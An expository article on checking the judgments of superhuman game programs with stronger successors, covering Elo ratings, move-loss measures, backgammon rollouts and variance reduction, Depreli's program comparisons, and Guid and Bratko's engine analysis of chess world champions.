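# Using Stronger AI Systems to Check the Judgments of Earlier Superhuman Ones

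## What it means to check a judgment with a stronger system

Computer programs play backgammon, chess and Go better than any person does, and newer programs keep beating older ones. When no human is strong enough to judge a program's decision, the best available check may be a later, stronger program. Players and researchers have used such programs for decades to check single famous moves, the careers of world champions, and the older programs that earlier researchers had relied on for their own checks.

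In a well-known 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo, made by DeepMind, played the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) called the move "decisive" because the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo about a hundred moves later. David Wu, who created the newer and stronger Go program KataGo, wrote in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* that the move hardly changes modern programs' evaluation of the position, and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. Hassabis judged the move by how the game turned out, while Wu compared it with the alternatives AlphaGo had at the time.

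In this example, KataGo is the referee, the system whose evaluations are used to judge another's decisions. AlphaGo is the predecessor and KataGo the successor. KataGo's evaluations are still estimates, however good. The ground truth would be the correct answer, established independently of the referee's evaluations, and nobody has that for a Go position only 36 moves into the game.

### Good decisions and good results

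People find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result should not have affected their view of the thinking. They still rated the same decision higher when it had ended well. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but a preregistered replication with 692, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found the effect again.

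Games have the same problem. Ismail (2022) points out in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* that the dice in backgammon can make a bad move turn out well. Chess and Go have no dice, but an opponent's later blunder can have the same effect.

The usual remedy is to collect more results, and the Elo rating is the standard way of adding them up. It is a scale of playing strength on which a difference of *x* points predicts the share of the points that the stronger player will score:

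expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

Under the Elo formula, two equally rated players are each expected to score 50% of the points in a match, and a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score just under 76%. A player who scores more than expected gains rating points, and one who scores less loses them. The World Chess Federation requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. The developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, report that version 19 gains up to 44 points on version 18. With a 44-point lead, version 19 would be expected to score about 56% of the points in a match between the two.

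Results accumulate slowly, though. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The US Chess Federation treats a rating as provisional when it rests on 25 games or fewer. Comparing top programs takes even more games, because they mostly draw. In an example from the Stockfish project's guide, a program wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. The rating formula converts this convincing victory into a difference of only about 60 points, and measuring such gaps accurately usually takes tens of thousands of games.

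A single game, though, contains dozens of decisions. Regan used a chess program to estimate ratings from the moves alone, ignoring who won, and the margin of error narrowed as the number of moves grew. Two games that the computer Deep Thought played against Garry Kasparov in 1989 gave 53 usable moves and a rating of 2265, plus or minus 815, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful. Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov in 1997 gave 205 moves and a margin of 190. A combined 1,668 moves by four programs at the 2015 computer championship gave a margin of 50. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) applies the same idea to living players, using the quality of each move to update the rating so that it settles sooner. These methods all require a way to grade a move without waiting for the game to end.

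### How an engine evaluates a position

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. One of the two parts of a classical engine is an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking ahead. It counts material in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350, a rook around 500 and a queen between 850 and 1,000. The function then adjusts the total for features such as king safety.

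The other part is search. Engines count depth in ply, where one ply is one move by one side. Write *e*₀(*p*) for the bare evaluation of a position *p*, always from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. The value after a search of *d* ply is then

*e*_d(*p*) = the largest value of −*e*_(d−1)(*p′*) over all positions *p′* that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is needed because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player to move. The engine computes this value to a depth of one ply, then two, then three. The number it finally shows is the evaluation of a position many moves away, assuming both sides play the best moves the engine could find. With unlimited depth, the procedure would return the true result of the game.

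No engine comes close to that. According to the Stockfish guide, a program that examined every move would stall at a depth of eight or perhaps ten ply, even at millions of positions per second, and finding a checkmate in five moves takes nine. Engines therefore prune, dropping unpromising moves early and returning to them only in deeper rounds. At high depth, Stockfish 15.1 followed about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each ply. As a result, it misses some short checkmates that a search without pruning would find at a lower depth.

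Go programs calculate their numbers differently. In an interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a neural network that takes in a board and produces a list of plausible next moves with their probabilities (the policy prior), along with each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the suggested moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and revises the first estimates. Stockfish now combines the two approaches, using a small, fast network in place of the hand-written evaluation function.

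Either way, the output is an estimate that can change when the engine gets more time. Wu gives the example of small 9×9 Go boards, where KataGo often shows a winning chance of around 70%. Under perfect play, a position is a win, a loss or exactly balanced, so the 70% reflects the program's uncertainty rather than a property of the position.

### Units, and the loss of a move

The units of evaluation differ from game to game. Go programs give a chance of winning and often a margin in points of territory. In backgammon some wins count double or triple, so programs use equity, the expected number of points won from a position. If a player wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, with a quarter of each counting double, the equity is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, ignoring the doubling cube.

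Chess evaluations are still given in centipawns, although the name has become misleading. Since the end of 2022, Stockfish has scaled its evaluations so that an advantage of 1.00 (100 centipawns) means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whatever the material on the board.

In any of these units, the definition on which everything else depends is short:

loss of a move = referee's value of the best move − referee's value of the move played

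If the referee scores the best move at +30 centipawns for the player and the move played at −20, the loss is 50 centipawns. The average loss is the mean over all of a player's moves. Ismail instead measures losses in points, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point, and adds them up over a game. In 20 million games on the chess site Lichess, the total came to 1.97 points per player per game. A player can lose more than the one point a win is worth because the opponent's mistakes restore the lost advantage.

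"Best" in this definition means the best move the referee found. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) write in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* that the engine's choice in their own measure is not necessarily the best possible move, but is on average better than any human could devise.

Raw centipawns have a further weakness, which is that they do not mean the same thing in every position. Lichess therefore converts them into a winning chance with a logistic curve. Its formula simplifies to

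Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The small mistake above, from +30 to −20, lowers the winning chance from 52.8% to 48.2%. A mistake of 300 centipawns can be a disaster or a trifle, depending on where the player stood before:

| Value of best move | Value of move played | Win% before | Win% after | Loss in winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 50.0 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| +600 | +300 | 90.1 | 75.1 | 15.0 |
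| +900 | +600 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 6.4 |
| +1200 | +900 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 2.3 |

An average in centipawns counts all four mistakes equally, so a player who relaxes in won positions will look careless while risking very little. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which tests chess commentary, therefore bases its move-quality labels on the difference in winning chance.

The conversion also depends on an assumption about who will finish the game. Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated about 2300, and the curve gives an advantage of 100 centipawns a value of 59%. When two copies of Stockfish play, the side with the same advantage wins half the games and draws nearly all the rest, scoring about 75% of the points. Regan found that the curve also varies with strength among humans, and is roughly 60% steeper for players rated around 2600 than for those around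 1600.

Move loss also cannot record a gain because, as Lichess explains, a strong move only preserves the value that the position already had. The finest move in a championship and an obvious recapture both score zero, which is also the best score that AlphaGo's 37th move could have received. The measure doesn't account for a move's difficulty or for the opponent. Ismail notes that top players sometimes choose a move they know to be inferior because it gives a human opponent more chances to make a mistake.

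### What could prove the referee wrong

When a stronger system disagrees with an earlier one, the stronger system may be wrong. Whether anyone can find out depends on what kind of ground truth the question has.

A referee's verdict is either right or wrong when the exact answer for a position is known. Tablebases, which are databases of perfect play, cover every chess position with up to seven pieces, and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved by computation in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Exact results in Go are much more limited. Wu puts the largest fully proven board at 5×5 or possibly 5×6, compared with the normal 19×19, and Husna and Müller (2024) add exact results for certain endgame puzzles in which the board splits into independent regions.

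In other cases, repeated play can estimate the answer. Backgammon programs use rollouts, which play a position to the end many times and average the results. More repetitions reduce the effect of the dice, but they don't correct errors in how the program plays, which affect the average however many games it plays.

A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but only later. Someone who predicts in January that a country will be in recession by December has to wait to find out whether they were right. By then, a newer system may have information about what happened, in which case its assessment of the January forecast is no longer independent.

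Some judgments can never be checked against a ground truth. For example, nobody will observe how a policy that a government rejected would have worked. This is partly true of the chess commentary that Hebbar and colleagues studied. Software can establish whether a queen attacks a bishop, but they had to ask human experts whether a comment picked out the ideas that matter. When a language model judged without such help, it gave one comment 4.9 out of 5 although two of the comment's three main claims were false. They attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the model it judges.

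### The assumption behind the practice

All of these checks assume that a system which wins more also judges each single decision better. This assumption is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. In a collection of 1.7 million games between engines, Ismail had each engine grade its opponent's moves by comparing its own evaluations just before and after each move. A single, perfectly consistent referee would never measure a loss below zero, but the five best engines had negative losses. Stockfish's was −0.14 points per game, because its opponents, most of them weaker, repeatedly evaluated its moves as better than they had calculated. Clarity, a much weaker engine, had a loss of +0.24.

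But these are totals over whole games, and so is an Elo rating. A program can earn a high total while being unreliable in some kinds of position. The pruning that makes Stockfish so strong overall, for example, also makes it miss some short checkmates. Regan reports a test in which a modern engine on a smartphone crushed a ten-year-old one running on hardware fifty times faster, so such shortcuts clearly help, but only on average. In Go, Wu considers the top programs far better than people at weighing long-term advantages, yet says that professionals can still occasionally outcalculate them in sharp tactical fighting. A program like this deserves less trust as a referee on tactical moves than on quiet ones, and its rating doesn't show the difference.

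Similarity between the two systems can also distort the check. Regan concedes that the ratings computed from moves are "really measuring similarity" to Rybka 3, the engine that graded the moves. A successor that learned the game in much the same way as its predecessor will tend to agree with it for that reason alone, so a mistake they both make will be counted as a good move.

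## Backgammon programs judged by their successors

Since the early 1990s, backgammon players have several times replaced the program they use as the standard for judging moves. In 2012, a group of players used a new standard program to check the old one. Backgammon is therefore a good case for studying how such a program's own mistakes affect its judgments.

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each around the board and then off it. An ordinary win is worth one point, a gammon (when the loser has taken off no checkers) two, and the rare backgammon three. Either player can offer to double the stakes, using a marker called the doubling cube, and the opponent must accept or give up the game at the old stake. A program has to choose both checker plays and cube actions, and it can be much better at one than at the other.

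### Luck in match scores

TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM and trained through self-play, changed expert play. In 1993, version 2.1 played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Tesauro (1995) recounts in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that Robertie trailed until the last game and won the session by one point. In 1998, version 3.1 lost to Malcolm Davis, another leading player, by 8 points over 100 games.

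Neither margin is large enough to show who played better. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, first published in 1996, Tesauro and Galperin (2025) ran test matches of 5,000 to 30,000 games without the doubling cube and reported the uncertainty that remained in the averages. Their figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 1.4 points for a single game. The uncertainty in a total score grows with the square root of the number of games, so luck alone would typically shift a 40-game score by 6 to 9 points and a 100-game score by 10 to 14. The doubling cube makes these swings larger.

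### How a rollout works

To compare two moves, an analyst has a program roll out the position after each one, playing both sides to the end of the game thousands of times with new dice rolls. The difference between the two average results measures how much worse the weaker move is.

Tesauro and Galperin put the usual difference in value between rival moves at around 0.01 points, and detecting it takes 10,000 games or more per move. With about 20 legal moves, a single decision could need hundreds of thousands of games. Dropping the hopeless candidates early cuts this to tens of thousands. Each game contains 25 to 30 moves, so the program makes about a million moves to check one decision.

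One shortcut is truncation, in which the program stops each game after a few moves and records its own evaluation of the position instead of a final result. This saves time and removes the luck of the later rolls. Tesauro and Galperin found it at least ten times faster, but errors in the evaluation enter the average. According to the manual of GNU Backgammon, a free program, truncation adds no error near the end of a game if the program can look up the exact winning chance in a database.

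Variance reduction, which the commercial program Jellyfish introduced in 1996, works by subtracting the luck from each result. The program evaluates the position after each of the 36 possible rolls, and then

luck of a roll = evaluation after the roll − average evaluation over all 36 rolls

Montgomery (2000), in *Variance Reduction*, explains the method with a position from the very end of a game. Blue wins at once by rolling doubles, which has a chance of 1/6. Otherwise White rolls and wins, except for a 1/4 chance of failing to take off the last checker. Blue's true winning chance is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%. The game can go three ways:

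| Course of the game | Result for Blue (%) | Blue's luck | Result minus luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls doubles | 100 | +62.5 | 37.5 |
| Blue doesn't, White fails | 100 | −12.5 + 75 = +62.5 | 37.5 |
| Blue doesn't, White succeeds | 0 | −12.5 − 25 = −37.5 | 37.5 |

With perfect evaluations, one game gives the right answer. Real evaluations leave some of the luck in, but they don't bias the average, because the luck values over the 36 rolls always average zero. Montgomery tested this by reversing the sign of every luck value, so that good rolls counted as bad ones. After 30 games, the adjusted average was 35.8% and the plain average 36.7%, both close to the true value. The reversal only made the estimate noisier, so it took about four adjusted games to match the precision of one ordinary game.

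Montgomery estimates that, with a normal program, one adjusted game is worth about 25 ordinary ones. Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, is more cautious, expecting it to be worth ten or more where the program evaluates the positions well and perhaps three where it doesn't.

### Errors that more games cannot remove

Zare sums up what a rollout measures in one equation:

final result = initial equity + net luck + net skill

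The analyst wants to know the initial equity but observes only the final result. Truncating the rollout adds another term to the right-hand side, the bias of the evaluation at the point where the game stops.

The random error in a rollout comes from net luck and shrinks as the number of games grows. In one of Zare's examples, five rollouts of the same position, each 36 games long, gave values from 0.625 to 0.955 points for an immediate double. Doubling came out ahead in four of the five. A rollout of 1,440 games gave 0.815 points, with doubling clearly ahead.

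If two moves are evaluated in separate rollouts with margins of error *a* and *b*, the margin for the difference between their estimated values is √(*a*² + *b*²). With margins of 0.006 and 0.008, the estimates must differ by more than 0.010 before luck with the dice becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap.

A rollout can be systematically wrong when the program makes worse mistakes for one side than for the other, a difference called net skill. Equally serious mistakes cancel, but in some positions one player has hard choices and the opponent has almost none. Zare rolled out such a position, in which one player is trying to contain a single enemy checker. A strong setting of the program Snowie 3 valued it at 0.542 ± 0.017 for the player with the hard choices. Jellyfish, which was known to handle such positions badly, valued it at 0.464 ± 0.004 after 9,000 games. More games would have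 reduced Jellyfish's statistical error but not its systematic error.

Weak programs can produce useful rollouts. Tesauro reports that experts relied for years on a program called Expert Backgammon, which did not play at expert level, and found its rollouts of checker plays reliable in most normal positions. TD-Gammon's evaluations were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, ten times the typical gap between two moves. But the positions after two candidate moves are similar, so the network's errors on both are nearly equal and it still ranks them correctly.

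Cube decisions have less of this protection because whether to accept a double depends on how good the position is in absolute terms. GNU Backgammon therefore recommends truncated rollouts more for choosing between moves than for estimating winning chances.

Tesauro and Galperin also checked whether grading moves by rollout agrees with the results of actual games. They had TD-Gammon roll out every legal move in about 800 positions and used the results to calculate each player's average loss per decision. One simple program, strengthened by rollouts during play, lost 0.0124 points, against 0.0120 for TD-Gammon at its basic setting, and the two were almost level over 5,000 games. Another lost only 0.0075 points and beat TD-Gammon by 0.04 points per game. The move grades therefore matched the game results, and they took a small fraction of the computing time. A match of 5,000 games at ten seconds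 per move took about 350 hours on 32 processors of a supercomputer.

When TD-Gammon used thorough truncated rollouts to choose its moves, its average loss fell to 0.0018, well below the 0.005 to 0.006 that researchers estimated for the best humans. The researchers advised being "somewhat suspicious" of the 0.0018 figure because the same network had produced the grades. A smaller network tested in the same way still scored 0.0032, so self-grading probably doesn't fully explain the low loss.

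### TD-Gammon's matches decision by decision

Rollouts of the Robertie and Davis matches lead to different conclusions than the scores do. Against Robertie, TD-Gammon lost 0.163 points per game through checker plays and 0.013 through cube decisions, while Robertie lost 0.188 and 0.081. In total, the program lost 0.093 fewer points per game, an advantage of nearly 4 points over the 40 games. Luck could easily hide an advantage of that size, and Robertie won the match by one point.

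The gap in checker play was wider against Davis, with TD-Gammon losing 0.050 points per game through errors and Davis losing 0.183. Over 100 games that difference is worth about 13 points, yet TD-Gammon lost by 8. Bad luck was part of the reason, but in one game TD-Gammon also made a poor double and then lost a gammon at the raised stakes, losing 32 points. The checker-play figures don't include that double. Tesauro had trained the network without the cube and added a formula for doubling afterwards, so the program was weakest at doubling decisions, which could lose it the most points.

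By then experts were already using TD-Gammon to check their own habits. For some 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. The opponent may hit that checker, but otherwise the player can soon build a strong position. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured a safer move with one of the two rearmost checkers. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and in 1995 Tesauro wrote that the slot had virtually disappeared.

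Tesauro also describes a move by Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Three world-class commentators approved of it. TD-Gammon rated another move higher, and its rollout estimated that move to be better by nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted this result, although the same program had both proposed the alternative and evaluated it.

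### Snowie 4 and the earlier rollouts

The next generation of programs overturned some of these verdicts. In 2002, Silver's *Snowie 4* compared the newly released Snowie 4 with published rollouts by its predecessors. The first surprise was that Snowie 4 preferred the slot for an opening 2-1 in almost every situation, though no rollout by the earlier programs had favoured it. By 2006, players were slotting with an opening 2-1 again.

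Silver then went through two annotated matches. For an early move in the 1996 World Cup final, Jellyfish had rolled out three candidates at least 1,296 times each and put them within 0.016 points of one another. Snowie 4's evaluation ranked Jellyfish's first choice last, 0.050 points behind the best. This ranking came from an evaluation, not a rollout, so it might have been less reliable than Jellyfish's.

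A position from a 2001 doubles final is better evidence because Silver also had Snowie 4 roll it out. The players chose 13/11 6/5, which means moving one checker from the 13-point to the 11-point and another from the 6-point to the 5-point. Snowie 3's rollout had ranked this move first and 24/22 6/5 third, 0.034 points behind. Snowie 4's rollout ranked 24/22 6/5 first by 0.031 points. Without the doubling cube, the gap was 0.024 points with a combined margin of error of about 0.011, so luck in the new rollout is unlikely to explain the result. The two programs probably played or evaluated the later positions differently.

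Twice in the same match, Snowie 4's results supported a human who had rejected Snowie 3's rollout. The commentator had defended one move as "more consistent with White's plan", although Snowie 3's rollout ranked a safer move higher. Snowie 4 put the commentator's choice ahead by 0.012 in its evaluation and 0.024 in its rollout. A few moves later, Kit Woolsey, one of the game's most respected analysts, wrote of Snowie 3's first choice, "I'm not inclined to believe it." Snowie 4's rollout put Woolsey's alternative ahead by 0.020 points.

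But Snowie 4 also made a serious mistake. In the final of the 2002 Japan Open, Frank Talbot made a move that Snowie 4's strongest playing setting graded as a blunder costing 0.125 points. Silver saw no logic in this. Talbot had 13 rolls out of 36 that would bring the rear checkers to a better point, and the program's recommended move would have reduced them to 11. A rollout of 1,296 games, each cut off only after 19 moves, confirmed the objection. It put Talbot's move 0.005 points behind the best move, which the original evaluation had ranked sixth, and Snowie 4's recommendation 0.084 points behind.

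The rollout used the same program at a shallower setting, so the correction came from playing the position further, not from a stronger player. A system can therefore find some of its own mistakes if it gets more time and a different procedure. Silver's examples don't show how common either kind of reversal was, because Silver, a newcomer to the game by his own account, hand-picked them to show what had changed.

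### Depreli's studies

*Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes Michael Depreli's systematic counts of the programs' errors, from studies in 2005 and 2010 and a 2012 update. The design was much the same each time. Two programs played 500 games, several programs analysed every position, and rollouts settled the decisions where they disagreed. Each program's score was its total loss in points over those decisions.

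Rolling out the positions where the programs chose different moves makes better use of the games than the match score does, because those are the positions where one program can gain on another. Tom Keith, who answers readers' questions about the studies, considers 500 games too few to separate programs of such similar strength by score, even with variance reduction. However, the rollouts miss any mistake that all the programs made, because nobody rolled out the positions where they agreed.

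The 2005 study had Snowie 3.2 play GNU Backgammon 0.12. It kept only errors above 0.029 points, which left 626 disputed positions. Depreli rolled these out with Snowie 3.2, or with Snowie 4 for the tricky ones. GNU Backgammon 0.14 had the lowest total error at 11.009, followed by its version 0.13 at 11.905 and Snowie 4 at 12.531. Snowie 3 had 20.256 and Jellyfish 28.674, even though Jellyfish played about as well as the best humans.

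For 2010, Snowie 4 played GNU Backgammon 0.14. BGBlitz and the new program Extreme Gammon joined them in the analysis. This time errors of any size counted, which raised the number of decisions to 4,903. Volunteers rolled them out with GNU Backgammon, generally for up to 1,296 games each.

Two years later another team repeated the comparison using a stronger program, Extreme Gammon 2, as the reference. The program played at least 1,296 games per rollout and continued until the error was below 0.005. The 2012 ranking covers only versions 1 and 2 of Extreme Gammon.

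| Program and setting | Total error, 2010 (GNU referee) | Total error, 2012 (Extreme Gammon 2 referee) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Gammon 1, XGR+ | 16.354 | 13.303 |
| Extreme Gammon 1, 5-ply | 22.774 | 19.488 |
| Extreme Gammon 1, 4-ply | 26.413 | 21.760 |
| Extreme Gammon 1, XGR | 27.150 | 22.232 |
| Extreme Gammon 1, 3-ply | 35.689 | 31.228 |
| GNU Backgammon, 4-ply | 29.094 | – |
| GNU Backgammon, 2-ply | 42.417 | – |
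| Snowie 4, 3-ply | 45.003 | – |
| BGBlitz, 3-ply | 66.568 | – |
| Extreme Gammon 2, XGR++ | – | 4.232 |
| Extreme Gammon 2, XGR+ | – | 6.608 |
| The 2010 referee's own choices | – | 6.339 |

The settings whose names begin with XGR choose each move by a short truncated rollout. XGR+, for example, plays 360 games of seven ply.

Both referees rank the five settings of Extreme Gammon 1 in the same order, which is reassuring for anyone who used the 2010 ranking. Researchers who rank chess players with different engines look for the same stability. This was not a hard test, since all five settings belong to one program and differ mainly in how much they calculate.

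Their totals, however, fell by 12 to 19%. When Maik Stiebler converted the 2010 totals into error rates, it was unclear whether a better referee would raise or lower them. One likely reason for the drop is noise. If luck in a rollout makes a weaker move look better than the correct one, the referee counts the difference against a program that chose correctly. The longer rollouts of 2012 would have produced fewer of these false errors, and the new referee also played better. But Extreme Gammon 2 may simply have favored some of the same moves as its older version. A falling total for Snowie or GNU Backgammon would have helped rule this out, but neither was in the 2012 ranking.

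The last row of the table comes from Xavier Dufaure de Citres, the developer of Extreme Gammon, who scored the 2010 GNU rollouts against the new ones. Their total error was 6.339, less than half the 13.303 of the best program they had judged. They were therefore accurate enough to judge the programs of their time, but not Extreme Gammon 2, whose best setting had a total error of 4.232. If the GNU rollouts had graded that setting, many of the errors they found would have been their own. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* adds that some of the 6.339 must come from mistakes in the new rollouts, though presumably the smaller part.

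Nobody has checked the 2012 referee with a third one in the same way, so it may have been biased towards its own family of programs. The earlier studies give some reason to doubt a strong effect. GNU Backgammon ranked ahead of Snowie in 2005 with a Snowie referee, and Extreme Gammon ranked first in 2010 with a GNU referee. GNU Backgammon's total error was 12% below Snowie 4's when Snowie was the referee, but its 2-ply setting was only 6% below when GNU Backgammon was the referee. If GNU Backgammon were biased towards itself, the second gap should have been wider. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different games and different thresholds for an error.

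The totals also conceal that deeper search affected the two kinds of decision differently. Going from 2-ply to 3-ply reduced GNU Backgammon's checker-play errors from 33.247 to 29.313. But it raised cube errors from 9.170 to 17.834, mostly because the program doubled when it should have waited, and this made the deeper search worse overall. Using it as a referee would have given more accurate verdicts on moves but less accurate ones on doubles.

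All of these positions came from games between programs. Humans may reach other types of position more often. Some players believed Snowie was stronger in back games, in which a player who is far behind holds points in the opponent's home board.

### Extreme Gammon and its rivals in 2026

Extreme Gammon has several challengers in 2026, but none has clearly replaced it as the standard program for judging play. According to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Wikipedia's *eXtreme Gammon*, nearly all serious players study with it. The program's Performance Rating (PR) has become the usual measure of a player's skill. PR is the average equity lost per non-obvious decision, multiplied by 500, so lower is better. A PR of 2.5 or lower counts as world championship level.

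In February, BGBlitz (2026) released a test version with a new network, TachiAI VI, and called it the first new superhuman backgammon AI of the decade. Over 20 short matches, its 5-ply setting had an average performance rating (PR) of 0.29, a loss of about 0.0006 points per decision. The announcement doesn't name the referee used to judge the moves. With losses this small, the referee's own errors could easily be larger than the ones it is measuring.

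Users can also now choose between evaluators more easily, because the analysis program Polygammon has been able to load outside networks, called Hedgehog models, as additional evaluators since September. Polygammon's *Changelog* (2026) records this change but gives no figures for the models' strength.

The online platform Backgammon Galaxy has tested what happens when the referee changes. It took 1,721 positions in which its users had blundered and had each program estimate the equity both with and without a double. It then compared the estimates with two sets of long rollouts, one by Extreme Gammon (XG) and one by GNU Backgammon. The differences are in millipoints, or thousandths of a point:

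| Program and setting | Average distance from XG rollouts | Average distance from GNU rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Gammon, XG++ | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| Galaxy's GNU Deep Rollout | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| Extreme Gammon, XG+ | 28.9 | 25.5 |
| GNU Backgammon, 4-ply | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| BGBlitz, 5-ply | 67.1 | 65.2 |

The top two programs, Extreme Gammon at its best setting and the platform's version of GNU Backgammon, each rank first when their own family supplies the rollouts. BGBlitz, which belongs to neither family, is about 2 millipoints closer to the GNU rollouts than to Extreme Gammon's at four of its five settings. The GNU settings are 4 to 8 millipoints closer, so some 2 to 6 millipoints of their apparent accuracy probably come from their similarity to the program that supplies the rollouts. This effect hardly matters when programs are 20 or 30 millipoints apart, but it decides which one ranks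 first.

Backgammon Galaxy sells this analysis and has an interest in the result, but it concedes that it is hard to know whether to trust the GNU rollouts or the other set. The two sets differ by 17 millipoints on average, almost as much as the best programs differ from either.

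## Rating players of different eras with one engine

Elo ratings can't show whether the chess champion José Raúl Capablanca, who died in 1942, played better than Vladimir Kramnik, who was born in 1975, because a rating compares a player only with opponents of the same period. An engine can grade the moves of both. The first well-known study of this kind used an engine weaker than many of the players it evaluated, which started an argument about how strong the engine has to be.

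### Fourteen champions and one engine

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko (2006) analysed the title matches of fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Kramnik. The sample contained 1,397 games and more than 37,000 positions. They evaluated the play with a slightly modified version of Crafty, an open-source engine.

Crafty searched each position to 12 ply, or 13 in the endgame, and then followed forcing moves until the position was quiet. With a fixed depth, complicated positions receive more computing time, and every computer produces the same result. The work took 36 machines more than ten days. Guid and Bratko skipped the first 11 moves of each game because later champions could draw on decades more opening theory. They also left out positions where one side was already winning by more than two pawns, because a winning player often prefers a safe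 move to the best one and a losing player may gamble.

Each champion's score was the average loss per move. Capablanca came first with 0.101 pawns, or about 10 centipawns, and Kramnik was close behind with 0.106. Steinitz came last with 0.230.

Calm players make fewer mistakes partly because they get into fewer complicated positions, so Guid and Bratko also measured how difficult each position was. They had Crafty search the position to every depth from 2 to 12 ply. Whenever a deeper search produced a new best move, they added the gap between the evaluations of the best and second-best moves at that depth to the position's difficulty score. If the best move changed twice, at 5 ply with a gap of 0.20 pawns and at 9 ply with a gap of 0.35, the score was 0.55.

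They then sorted the moves by difficulty, in steps of 0.1, and calculated how each champion would have scored with the same mixture of positions:

expected loss = sum over all difficulty levels of (share of all champions' moves at that level × this player's average loss at that level)

| Player | Average loss | Average difficulty | Expected loss at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
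| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.146 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

The correction moved Kramnik ahead of Capablanca but otherwise changed little. Mikhail Tal, famous for wild attacking play, gained only 0.003 pawns from it.

One weakness of the correction is that it measures difficulty for Crafty, which may not match difficulty for people. Guid and Bratko suggested a psychological study to find out how well the two match. Crafty's evaluations are also least reliable in positions where its choice of best move keeps changing, so some of the larger losses in difficult positions may be the engine's mistakes rather than the champions'.

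### A referee weaker than the players

Crafty was rated about 2620, while world champions since Bobby Fischer have been rated around 2800. Many readers thought this made the results useless. The computer scientist Riis (2006) argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* that the study had only measured which champion played most like Crafty. By this measure, Crafty itself would come first, and engines stronger than Crafty would rank lower the stronger they were. Riis compared the study to "having a tone-deaf judge who was the greatest composer".

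Riis gave two examples of brilliant moves that Crafty misjudged at 12 ply. Crafty rated a rook capture by Fischer against Bent Larsen 0.41 pawns worse than another move, although only Fischer's move led to a clear win. It rated a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short more than two pawns worse than its first choice and left it out of its top 20. Neither game was in the study, which covered only title matches. Kasparov's average loss per move was 0.028 pawns higher than Capablanca's, so false penalties of two pawns would have to occur about once every 70 moves to explain the whole gap. Smaller misjudgments could have the same effect if they were more common.

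Guid and Bratko replied with a simple model, published alongside Riis's criticism. Let *p* be the player's chance of finding the best move, *q* the referee's chance, and *n* the number of inferior moves, each equally tempting. The player and the referee agree if both find the best move or if both make the same mistake:

measured accuracy = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *n*

Suppose three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the referee finds it 70% of the time, and there are ten inferior moves. Their measured accuracies are 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three are far too low, but the order is right, and the player who is only as good as the referee gets no advantage.

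By the same formula, even a weak referee can rank players correctly. Each percentage point of true accuracy adds *q* − (1 − *q*)/*n* points to the measured figure, so the players stay in the correct order as long as *q* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). With ten inferior moves, that threshold is 9.1%, the rate a referee would achieve by choosing at random. But if the referee finds the best move only 30% of the time, a true gap of ten points between two players shrinks to 2.3, and it takes about seven times as many positions to tell them apart as with the 70% referee.

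Riis disputed the model's assumption that the player and the referee make their mistakes independently. If Crafty misjudged Kasparov's deepest ideas more often than Capablanca's simple ones, a larger sample would not correct the error.

Guid and Bratko had some evidence against Riis's claim about stronger engines. When they used Crafty to grade five powerful chess computers in games against leading humans, the computers' average losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090 pawns, lower than any champion's. Crafty could therefore give good scores to play stronger than its own, at least in the 4 to 8 games available for each machine. The computers may have scored well partly because they played like Crafty.

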